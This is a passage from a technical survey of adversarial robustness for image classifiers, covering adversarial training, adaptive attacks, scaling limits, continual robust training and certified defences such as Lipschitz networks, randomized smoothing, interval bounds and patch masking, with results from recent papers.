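Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so designers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The program starts from a clean image, adds a small random perturbation, and then repeatedly moves every pixel value a fixed distance α in the direction that raises the loss:

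$$\delta \leftarrow \text{proj}_\varepsilon\big(\delta + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y))\big).$$

The projection, written proj, pulls any value that has left the budget back to its edge. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use a budget of 8/255 and ten steps of 2/255. If a pixel value starts 5 above its original brightness and the loss keeps rising with brightness, the first step takes it to 7 and the second to 9, which the projection reduces to 8. Ten steps of 2 can carry a value across its whole range, from 8 below the original to 8 above.

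The program then updates the model on the attacked image as if it were an ordinary training example:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y),$$

where η sets the size of the update. The next time the image comes up, the model has changed, so the program attacks it afresh. Ten attack steps make each update about nine times as expensive as an ordinary one. Bartoldson and colleagues use a common variant called TRADES, which combines the loss on the clean image with a penalty for any difference between the model's outputs on the clean and attacked images.

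### Training against a single step

Early adversarial training used a cheaper attack with one large step. For small perturbations, the loss is roughly linear:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i,$$

where $g_i$ is the slope of the loss for pixel value i. If each $\delta_i$ can be at most ε in size, the sum is largest when $\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(g_i)$. The attack therefore moves every value to the edge of its budget at once. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Each value has little effect, but even a photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them, counting three colours per pixel, and the effects add up.

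A model can learn to defeat the single-step attack without becoming robust. Suppose that, along the line from the clean image to the image the single-step attack produces, the loss is 0.1 at the start, 2.5 halfway and 0.2 at the end. The single-step attack fails because the model classifies the image at the end correctly. An attack that takes steps of 2/255 reaches the peak near 4/255, where the model is wrong. Training measures the loss only at the end of the line, so it doesn't penalize the peak. Models trained this way often resisted the single-step attack almost perfectly but failed against nearly every multi-step attack.

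Single-step training is a clear case of patching. It relied on the attacker always jumping to the edge of the perturbation budget, just as the radar filters relied on high jammer power and failed once the jammer reduced it.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the whole history of such defences as an exchange between defenders and attackers. Adversarial training countered single-step attacks, researchers responded with multi-step attacks, others proposed defensive distillation, and attackers broke that too. Cullen and colleagues conclude that defences without a proof are rarely more than a "best response" to particular attacks.

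Single-step adversarial training can fail, but researchers have found ways to prevent this, such as starting the attack from a random point or penalising a loss whose slope changes sharply within the perturbation budget. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, lists two such methods at 43.2 and 43.9 percent accuracy under a strong set of attacks. An influential multi-step method from 2018 scored 44.0 percent with a larger network. The number of steps matters less than whether the training attack finds points close to the worst ones within the budget.

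### Why one attack can stand in for others

Let $\delta_{PGD}$ be the perturbation that the training attack finds, and let g be the amount by which it falls short of the true maximum loss. Any other attack A that respects the budget searches the same set of images, so it cannot exceed that maximum:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta_A, y) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;=\; L(\theta, x+\delta_{PGD}, y) + g.$$

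If g is small, lowering the loss on the PGD attack also lowers the upper bound on the loss from any attack within the budget, including attacks not yet invented. Single-step training failed because g became large.

The same formula shows why adversarial training does not prove that a model is safe. A model is certainly right when its loss is below ln 2, about 0.69, because it then gives the correct class a probability above one half. If PGD reaches a loss of 0.3, the model is safe on that image provided g is below 0.39, but nobody knows g. Brau, Piras and colleagues point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) that the approximate attack gives only a lower bound on the worst loss. A proof needs an upper bound, which methods for certified robustness calculate.

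Tests suggest that g is usually small for models trained against a strong attack. The standard test is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks described in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help. An image counts as correct only if the model withstands all four attacks. Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained their models against ten-step PGD, note that accuracy under AutoAttack is typically only about one point lower than under 40-step PGD.

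By the definition used here, multi-step adversarial training is closer to hardening than to patching as long as the attacker's changes stay within the size limit, because it relies on that limit and not on the attacker's search method. However, the evidence that it works comes from the attacks people have tried.

### Adaptive attacks

AutoAttack uses the same settings for every model, so a defence can score well by disrupting those particular attacks. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Adaptive evaluations have repeatedly shown published defences to be weaker than their original tests suggested. Brau and colleagues describe this pattern for input filters and attack detectors as well as for changes to training.

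RobustBench records several examples, including MeanSparse, an operation that researchers add to a model after adversarial training. It replaces internal values close to their average with that average. A small change to the input may then leave those values unchanged, so the calculated gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. An adapted attack calculates the gradient using a smooth substitute for the operation. Another addition, a neural ODE block, processes its input by solving a differential equation. To test it, the evaluators made adversarial examples against the underlying model and tried them on the modified one.

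| Addition | Underlying model | With the addition, under AutoAttack | With the addition, under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the 2024 record holder | 73.7% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 model | 71.1% | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| Neural ODE block | 66.6% | 71.3% | 64.2% |

Each addition seemed to raise accuracy, but each modified model ended up slightly less accurate than the model it was meant to improve. Four other defences published between 2019 and 2020 did much worse, scoring between 0 and 1.4 percent on RobustBench, where an undefended model scores 0.

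An average can also hide weak points. Jung and Szyller (2026) deliberately created such points in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*. They relabeled the 1 percent of training images that seemed closest to a class boundary, giving each one a reference model's most likely wrong answer, and trained a new model with standard adversarial training. Attacks within a budget of 8/255 succeeded on 37 percent of ordinary images. On the relabeled images whose false labels the model had learned, perturbations within the same budget restored the original label 91 percent of the time.

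The second figure does not predict how attacks would fare on ordinary photographs, because the altered images actually show the original class, which probably makes the original label easier to restore. But the gap shows how much the result depends on which images an attacker picks. Even without looking for weak points, an attacker with several images to choose from has a large advantage. If a model withstands attack on 73.7 percent of images, it does so on all of ten randomly chosen images only about 5 percent of the time, since $0.737^{10} \approx 0.047$.

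### The limits of more computing

Most research on adversarial training uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. The usual $\ell_\infty$ budget is 8/255. The model that Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024 still ranks first on RobustBench. It classifies 93.7 percent of clean test images correctly, and 73.7 percent under AutoAttack. Brau and colleagues call it the current state of the art for robustness without a proof. Accuracy under attack has risen by about 30 points since 2018, but the best model still misclassifies about a quarter of attacked images, on a task that is nearly solved without an attacker.

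The record took a great deal of computing for such small pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues generated 300 million artificial images with another model and used more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations in training. To find out how much further this approach could go, they trained over 200 combinations of model and dataset and fitted a formula to the results. For artificial images as good as real ones, it is

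$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E,$$

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the model and dataset grow. The last term, E, remains however large they get, and it corresponds to an accuracy of about 90 percent.

Getting close to that plateau would take about $10^{30}$ operations, a billion times the computing used for the record. That is roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. The formula implies that the model and the dataset should grow at about the same rate, so each would have to grow about 30,000-fold. This extrapolates far beyond any experiment and assumes that training methods do not improve. Within the range they could test, Bartoldson and colleagues used the formula to find a model that scored one point higher than the previous record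 holder, with less than a third of its size and the same amount of computing for training.

The plateau may come partly from the test. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best model got wrong. If they would also have recognised every image the model got right, their average accuracy would be about 90 percent, close to the predicted plateau. The team judged that 727 of the 2,629 images no longer clearly showed the original object. In some, the attack had turned the object into something else, and most of the testers gave the same wrong answer as the model. Leaving out all 727 images raises the model's score to 79.5 percent.

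On images this small, a perturbation budget of 8/255 apparently allows changes that alter the correct answer for about 7 percent of the test set. The exact share is uncertain because the study used three human testers from one team.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy when nobody is attacking. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from RobustBench with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The table gives averages.

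| Task and budget | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Difference from ordinary models on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 points |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 points |

ImageNet has larger photographs in a thousand classes, and CIFAR-100 has small ones in a hundred. About half of the comparisons use a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 difference shrinks to 14 points, while the CIFAR-10 differences grow slightly. The best robust models do better than these averages, but a model with 93.7 percent accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images still makes more than twelve times as many mistakes as the best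 ordinary model, which has 99.5 percent accuracy.

### Attacks outside the budget

The argument that one attack can stand in for others applies only to attacks that search the same set of images. To test attacks outside that set, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, trained CIFAR-10 models against a single type of attack and then tried twelve types on each. The last column of the table shows results for a model trained with an extra penalty for changes in its scores when random noise is added to the image.

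| Attack used in the test | Trained on $\ell_2$ | Trained on $\ell_\infty$ | Trained on $\ell_\infty$ with noise penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 91.1% | 85.5% | 78.0% |
| $\ell_2$, budget 0.5 | 70.0% | 59.4% | 60.3% |
| $\ell_\infty$, budget 8/255 | 29.4% | 51.0% | 40.6% |
| Spatial (StAdv: shifts pixels slightly) | 0.8% | 6.3% | 42.3% |
| Colour (ReColor) | 33.7% | 56.3% | 70.0% |
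| Gabor (striped noise) | 66.9% | 68.9% | 67.1% |
| Snow | 24.6% | 36.8% | 33.4% |
| Pixel (coarse blocks) | 15.0% | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| JPEG (changes to the compressed image) | 64.2% | 54.0% | 60.1% |
| Elastic (stretching) | 45.1% | 51.0% | 49.2% |
| Wood (wood-grain pattern) | 70.9% | 64.2% | 64.6% |
| Glitch | 80.3% | 75.9% | 67.1% |
| Kaleidoscope (coloured shapes) | 30.1% | 39.4% | 38.4% |
| Worst of the twelve for each image | 0.1% | 1.3% | 8.4% |

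The high figures are hard to interpret because the comparison includes no undefended model. An accuracy of 76 percent against glitches may mean that the protection carries over or that the attack is weak at the chosen strength. The low figures are easier to interpret, and they show that training against either $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ attacks gives almost no protection against the spatial attack.

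Geometry explains part of this, since neither budget contains the other. An $\ell_\infty$ attack that changes all 3,072 values by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of about 1.7, over three times the $\ell_2$ budget. An $\ell_2$ attack can spend its whole budget on one value and change it by about 127/255, which is beyond the $\ell_\infty$ limit. A spatial attack can exceed both budgets, because moving a black edge across a white background by one pixel can change some values by the full 255.

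The bottom row is most relevant when an attacker can choose among techniques. It counts an image as correct only if the model withstands all twelve attacks, and almost no image passes for the two models without the penalty. The average across the twelve attacks is 44 percent for the $\ell_2$ model and 49 percent for the $\ell_\infty$ model, which makes both look much safer than they are. Similarly, a radar with a strong fix for false ranges is still vulnerable if false directions are easy to create.

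The noise penalty is a modest form of hardening because it helps against several attacks not used in training. It also reduces accuracy by 7.5 points on clean images and by 10 points against the attack used in training.

### When the model learns the attack's traces

Protection can be uneven even when the training data include every attack in the test. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) studied network intrusion detection systems, which classify records of network traffic as normal or malicious. Alatawi altered malicious records using eight methods designed to make one neural network classify them as normal, then tested the altered records on fifteen detection models.

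Without a defence, the altered records escaped detection 56 percent of the time on average. Adversarial training lowered the average to 25 percent, but results varied widely by attack. PGD succeeded 5 percent of the time and the single-step method 3 percent. ZOO, which estimates gradients by querying a model, succeeded 44 percent of the time, and CW∞, which searches for very small changes, succeeded 39 percent of the time. Combining several models without adversarial training cut CW∞'s success rate to 9 percent, but PGD then succeeded 98 percent of the time.

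The best defence combined many adversarially trained models. It stopped seven of the eight methods completely and reduced ZOO's success rate to 27 percent. This is a good result against known attacks, but Alatawi did not test methods absent from the training data or adapt any attack to the defended models. The altered records were lists of numbers rather than working network traffic, so a real attacker might not be able to produce all of them.

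Alatawi generated the attacks for this defence once, against a separate network, and gave them their own label, "adversarial". The defended models could therefore succeed by recognising the traces that each attack method leaves. Those traces are easy to recognise, since another of Alatawi's models could tell the eight methods apart with 97 percent accuracy. The min–max method instead generates new attacks as the model changes, so the model cannot rely for long on the traces of old ones. Adversarial training on a fixed collection of attacks is therefore much closer to patching than min–max training is.

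### Adding defences as new attacks appear

Continual robust training is meant for settings where attackers will find new types of attack. The designer first trains a model against the known attacks. When a new type appears, a short further round of training, called fine-tuning, adds protection against it. Dai and colleagues count this as successful if the model's loss under the worst known attack stays within a looser limit during a grace period after a new attack appears, and within a stricter one afterwards. The grace period corresponds to the delay τ in the earlier calculation of how long a radar stays exposed.

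The main difficulty is that fine-tuning on a new attack can erase protection against old ones. Dai and colleagues started with a CIFAR-10 model trained on $\ell_2$ attacks and introduced spatial, $\ell_\infty$ and colour attacks in turn. In the first four rows of the table, each update used only the newest attack. The method in the last four rows also repeats earlier attacks, favouring those the model handles worst, and adds a penalty described below.

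| Stage | $\ell_2$ | Spatial | $\ell_\infty$ | Colour | Worst of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only: initial training | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% | 1.2% |
| After adding spatial | 45.5% | 54.5% | 6.1% | 42.0% | 5.9% |
| After adding $\ell_\infty$ | 70.5% | 11.2% | 41.6% | 63.5% | 7.7% |
| After adding colour | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% | 2.5% |
| Repetition and penalty: initial training | 69.8% | 48.2% | 34.0% | 65.5% | 31.3% |
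| After adding spatial | 59.2% | 65.1% | 15.4% | 63.3% | 15.3% |
| After adding $\ell_\infty$ | 68.0% | 61.6% | 36.6% | 72.2% | 35.5% |
| After adding colour | 68.1% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 72.4% | 34.9% |

With the simple method, the model learned to resist the spatial attack and then lost nearly all of that protection in two updates. Würzburg crews had a similar problem when they changed frequency to escape noise and lost their protection from chaff.

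The penalty limits how far an attack can move the model's scores. If h(x) is the list of scores for image x and C(x) is the set of images an attack can reach from it, the penalty is the average over the training images of

$$\max_{x' \in C(x)} \|h(x') - h(x)\|_2.$$

Dai and colleagues prove that a model's losses under two attacks differ by at most a constant times the sum of the distances that the attacks can move the model's scores, plus a term for sampling error. If both distances are small, the model cannot do much worse under one attack than under the other. But a designer cannot calculate the distance for an undiscovered attack, and penalising the distance for a known attack may not reduce it.

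In this experiment, the penalty raised the model's accuracy against spatial attacks from 2 to 48 percent before the model had trained on any. It also reduced forgetting. When fine-tuning used only the spatial attack, accuracy against $\ell_2$ attacks fell from 69.7 to 45.5 percent without the penalty and from 69.8 to 62.2 percent with it. With both the penalty and repetition, the model kept 98 percent of its original accuracy against $\ell_2$ attacks and 90 percent of the accuracy it had gained against spatial ones.

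A fix can still weaken protection against attacks the designer has not yet encountered. Adding the spatial attack to training with the better method reduced accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ attacks from 34 to 15 percent and halved accuracy against the worst of the four attacks. Both recovered only after training included $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

The last update with this fine-tuning method took 3.4 hours. Training a new model on the worst of all four attacks took 61 hours and gave slightly better protection, with 37.4 percent of images surviving all four. A faster way to train from scratch, which picks one attack at random for each batch of images, took 13 hours and reached 30.8 percent. Fine-tuning therefore considerably shortens the time a model is exposed to a new attack, although Dai and colleagues found that training from scratch gave better protection on two other sets of images.

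Forgetting is hard to avoid because a neural network stores all its defences in the same parameters. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025) also reports that protection against past attacks gradually weakens as training continues. It proposes dividing the work among several expert networks and, as new attacks appear, adding routers that combine the experts' knowledge. This makes the model a little more like a radar warning receiver's threat library, where engineers can add an entry without rewriting the others.

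## Certified robustness

Unlike adversarial training, certification produces a certificate, which is a proof that one model gives the same answer for every x + δ with $\|\delta\| \le r$, where x is one particular input and r is the certified radius.

Certified accuracy at a budget ε is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a radius of at least ε. It is a lower limit on the true robust accuracy, because a proof can fail even when the model is safe. Accuracy under attack is an upper limit, because an attack can miss an adversarial example that exists:

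$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

This holds only if all three use the same norm and budget. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) report a network with 56 percent certified accuracy and 47 percent accuracy under attack, which would be impossible at a single budget. They used a Euclidean budget of 36/255 (about 0.14) for the proofs and 0.5 for the attacks, because researchers customarily use different budgets for the two.

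### Limiting how fast the scores can change

A network has a Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by some distance never moves its list of scores by more than L times that distance:

$$\|z(x+\delta) - z(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|\delta\|_2.$$

Let y be the winning class and M its margin over the runner-up, $M = z_y - \max_{j\ne y} z_j$. To change the answer, an attacker has to close the gap between y and some other class j. Suppose the attack changes the list of scores by a vector of length D. The gap shrinks fastest if the score for y falls and the score for j rises by the same amount, $D/\sqrt{2}$ each, which closes it by $\sqrt{2}D$. Since D is at most $L\|\delta\|_2$, the answer cannot change while $\sqrt{2}L\|\delta\|_2 < M$. The certified radius is therefore

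$$r = \frac{M}{L\sqrt{2}}.$$

For example, a margin of 0.6 with L = 1 gives a radius of 0.424. Researchers usually test Euclidean radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. The largest of these is 0.4235, so an image with this margin just passes.

A large margin is weak evidence of robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant, L, is known. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on one CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz-bounded network had a certified radius of about 0.24.

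Calculating the exact L of a large network is impractical, so designers multiply the constants of its layers to get an upper bound. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix, its constant is the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch a vector. The product can be far larger than L. Ten layers with a constant of 2 give a bound of 1,024, and a margin of 10 then gives a radius of only 0.007, even if no input is stretched twofold by every layer.

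Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem. They rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, so each layer's constant is exactly 1, and so is the product. Ordinary training would soon destroy this property because it adds a small correction to every number in the matrix. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, instead multiply the matrix by a small rotation at each step. They approximate the rotation to save time, and after each pass through the training data they replace the matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error. Their network combines information from neighbouring parts of an image by shifting some of its internal values one position sideways, up or down, which also preserves length.

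A network with L = 1 can still have tiny margins. Designers therefore train it to produce larger ones, typically by subtracting $L\sqrt{2}\varepsilon$ from the correct class's score before calculating the loss. To keep the loss low, the correct class's score must then exceed the others by enough to certify the prediction at ε.

Increasing L can improve accuracy on clean images, but increasing it too far reduces certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Chiron and colleagues found that a network with L = 1 classified 63 percent of clean images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 56 percent at 36/255. With L = 4, these figures rose to 78 and 62 percent. With L = 128, clean accuracy reached 89 percent, but certified accuracy fell below 1 percent.

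After training, a Lipschitz certificate takes almost no extra computation, since the margin comes from the same run that produces the answer. But the method does not suit standard transformers, the networks behind language models, because their attention layers multiply functions of the input by one another and so have no finite L. Researchers have built modified versions with a finite L, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older standard design for images.

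### Voting under random noise

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier f, including a transformer, because it does not examine the layers. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs f on many noisy copies of the image, and returns the most common answer. Suppose there are two classes and f gives the winning one with probability p. The certified radius is

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

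where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16.

The proof considers the classifier that would suffer most from a shift δ, among all those that give the winning class with probability p at x. By the same reasoning as in the Neyman–Pearson test, that classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. The boundary must lie at a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from x to give the right probability. After the shift, the winning class has probability

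$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half until $\|\delta\|_2$ reaches $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Any other classifier with the same p keeps at least this much of the vote.

With more than two classes, the radius is $\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely classes. Brau and colleagues point out that smoothing is also a Lipschitz method. If $\hat p(x)$ is the smoothed probability of a class, then $\Phi^{-1}(\hat p(x))$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ for any f.

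In practice, nobody can calculate p exactly, so the program estimates it from a sample and uses a lower confidence limit. This leaves a small chance that the certificate is false. If all n noisy copies get the same answer, the limit at 99.9 percent confidence is $0.001^{1/n}$. With σ = 0.5, a unanimous vote of 1,000 copies certifies a radius of 1.23, and one of 100,000 certifies 1.91. Cullen and colleagues note that the runs are independent, so many processors can share them, but certifying one answer at the larger radius still takes 100,000 runs.

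More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also makes images harder to recognise, which lowers p. A σ of 0.5 is already half the range from black to white.

### Pushing intervals through a network

Interval bound propagation replaces each pixel value with the range of values an attacker could give it, then calculates the possible range of every later value. It suits an $\ell_\infty$ budget, which gives each pixel its own interval. If a layer computes $Wx + b$ and its inputs have midpoints c and half-widths ρ, then its outputs have

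$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad \rho' = |W|\,\rho,$$

where |W| is the matrix W with every entry made positive. Many networks follow this with a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so the program does the same to both ends of each interval.

Take two pixels with brightness u = 0.6 and v = 0.4, and two neurons that compute

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(u+v), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(u-v).$$

The correct class's margin is $h_1 - h_2$, which is 0.8 for the clean image. The classification stays correct as long as the margin is above zero.

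| Budget for each pixel | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Calculated range of the margin | True range of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.7 | −0.2 to 1.5 | 0.3 to 1.3 |

With a budget of 0.10, the lowest calculated margin is 0.4, so the proof succeeds. With a budget of 0.25, the proof fails even though no attack can succeed. The calculation combines the lowest $h_1$ with the highest $h_2$, which cannot occur together because the first requires u = 0.35 and the second requires u = 0.85.

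A program can still prove the answer safe by splitting the problem into two cases. If u is at least v, the margin is 2v, which is at least 0.3. If u is less than v, the second neuron outputs zero and the margin is u + v, which is at least 0.5. But each neuron whose sign is uncertain can double the number of cases, so thirty could require over a billion. Modern verifiers calculate tighter bounds to rule out many cases at once, but the number of cases still grows exponentially in the worst case.

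Designers can also train a network to make the intervals useful by calculating the loss from the worst scores the intervals allow. Crude intervals work better for this than tighter bounds. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites earlier work that attributes this to tighter bounds making the loss less continuous and harder to minimise.

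Their own method, AD-CERT, combines intervals with adversarial training. They first train a teacher network on attacked images. A student network of the same design then learns to give attacked images the same answers the teacher gives the clean versions. A second part of the student's loss pushes up the worst margin that the intervals allow, and a number α between 0 and 1 weights this part. On one set of photographs, reducing α from 0.05 steadily improved clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy also improved at first, then dropped sharply.

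### What current models can prove

Hu and colleagues report the following results for LipNeXt under Euclidean budgets. The networks have 256 to 512 million parameters, and the two for CIFAR images were also trained on artificial photographs. Tiny-ImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

| Images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
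| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

On CIFAR-10, this is 3.4 points better than the best earlier method listed at 36/255, and 1.3 points better at 108/255. On the full ImageNet, a network with two billion parameters reaches 57.0 percent clean accuracy and 41.2 percent certified accuracy at 36/255. A separate network of the same size, trained to certify a radius of 1, reaches 41.0 percent clean and 22.4 percent certified accuracy, compared with 14.2 percent certified for the previous best Lipschitz network listed at that radius. A radius of 1 is still small for a large photograph. Spread evenly over 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, a change of this size alters each value by less than 1/255.

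AD-CERT's results for certified robustness and for robustness to AutoAttack can be compared directly, because Melis and colleagues tested both at the same $\ell_\infty$ budget.

| Images and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Teacher | 99.4% | 93.8% | about 0 |
| | AD-CERT student | 98.9% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0 |
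| | AD-CERT student | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0 |
| | AD-CERT student | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 46.8% | 33.2% | about 0 |
| | AD-CERT student | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each image and failed to prove robustness for any of the first ten, so Melis and colleagues put the teachers' certified accuracy at about zero. This does not mean that the teachers are easy to attack. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the teacher's true robust accuracy could lie almost anywhere below 42 percent, while the student's lies between 35.8 and 36.7 percent. A designer who chooses the student gets this narrower range but loses 20 points of clean accuracy and about five points of accuracy under today's attacks.

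The highest certified accuracy in the AD-CERT comparison at 8/255 is 40.4 percent, from SortNet, an older network whose unusual layers suit this budget. The best adversarially trained model withstands AutoAttack on 73.7 percent of images under the same norm and budget. Some of that gap comes from scale, since the AD-CERT networks have only seven layers and were trained on far less data. But scale alone does not produce certificates. The verifier failed on the small teacher networks, which suggests it would also fail on the best adversarially trained model.

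### Covering up a patch

A sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels by a large amount, so the budgets used so far describe it poorly. Researchers who study such attacks let the attacker place one square patch of limited size anywhere in the image and fill it with any pixel values.

PatchCleanser, a defence from 2022, hides parts of the image in turn. For a patch of 5 by 5 pixels in an image of 32 by 32, it uses 36 masks of 9 by 9 pixels, spaced 5 pixels apart. Wherever the patch is, at least one mask hides it completely. The program runs the classifier once with each mask and returns the answer if all 36 runs give the same one. If they don't, it takes each mask whose answer differs from the majority and adds every other mask to it in turn. If one of these minority answers stays the same whichever mask is added, the program returns it. Otherwise it returns the majority answer.

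To certify a clean image, the designer tests the classifier with each mask alone and with every pair of masks, 666 combinations. If the classifier is right every time, no patch of that size can change the final answer. One mask, m, hides the patch, so any combination that includes m makes the attacked image identical to the clean image under the same masks. The classifier therefore gets all of those combinations right. The program rejects a wrong dissenting answer because adding m changes it to the right one. If the majority is wrong, the right answer under m is a dissenting one, and the program accepts it because no second mask changes it.

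The proof requires the classifier to recognise the image with parts missing. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, found that ordinary classifiers of German road signs could almost never do this. A mask over the centre can hide the digits of a speed limit, and with an ordinary small network the defence certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test against a patch covering 2.4 percent of the image. To fix this, they trained the classifier on images covered by random pairs of the same masks, with extra weight on the centre.

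| Classifier and training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under the attack tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary | 93.8% | 1.7% | 72.8% |
| Small network, with masks | 93.2% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 96.1% | 4.8% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, with masks | 93.7% | 60.0% | 85.7% |

The last column probably overstates the protection, because Saxena and colleagues designed each patch to fool the undefended classifier and placed it at random. An adaptive attack would target the masking procedure. The true figure for the better ResNet-50 lies between 60.0 and 85.7 percent, subject to sampling error from the use of 2,000 test images.

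PatchCleanser is also slow, because the number of mask pairs grows as the square of the number of masks. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses one round of masks, placed so that exactly k of them completely cover any patch. If the predictions on the masked images disagree and one class appears exactly k times, it returns that class. Otherwise it returns the majority class. The paper reports certified accuracy up to 13.4 points higher than PatchCleanser's.

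The rule as described seems to leave a gap. Suppose there are 40 masks and k is 3. The three masks that hide the patch give the right answer, but the attacker may be able to influence the other 37. If 36 of those give the same wrong answer and one gives the right answer, the right answer appears four times. No class appears exactly three times, so the rule returns the majority answer, which is wrong. Unless some further condition excludes this case, agreement among the masks on the clean image does not prove that the answer is safe.

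PatchCleanser's certificate starts from a clean image with a known label, but a deployed system may receive an image that already contains a patch. *MRCert* (2026) proposes a masking defence that can certify that it recovers the correct label in that situation.

### Does a certificate make a model secure?

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, argue that certification ends the cycle of new attacks and new defenses. Certified accuracy remains valid against any attacker who stays within the perturbation budget, whereas accuracy under attack may fall when someone finds a better attack. They prove that if perturbations within the budget do not change the true labels, no such attacker can push a model's expected accuracy below its certified accuracy.

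Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate rules out a family of attacks, but they do not think it yet makes a model secure. A certificate shows that an answer is stable, even if the answer is wrong. Their example is a classifier that ignores its input and outputs the same class with probability 0.75. With σ = 0.5, randomized smoothing would give every image a certified radius of 0.34, even though most of the answers would be wrong.

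The user of a deployed system does not know the right label, so they cannot use a certificate to tell correct answers from mistakes. They also cannot use it to tell whether somebody has already altered the image. Suppose a photograph lies 0.2 from the boundary between two classes, and an attacker moves it 0.5 straight across. It is now 0.3 inside the wrong class, where it can have a certified radius of up to 0.3.

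Mangal and colleagues propose that the system reject any image whose certified radius is smaller than the attacker's budget. With a budget of 0.5, it would reject this image. When an image passes, the original lies within the certified radius, so the model would have given the original the same answer. Cullen and colleagues are right that a certificate alone proves little, but comparing its radius with a trustworthy budget does rule out a successful attack. The model could still have made an ordinary mistake on the original image.

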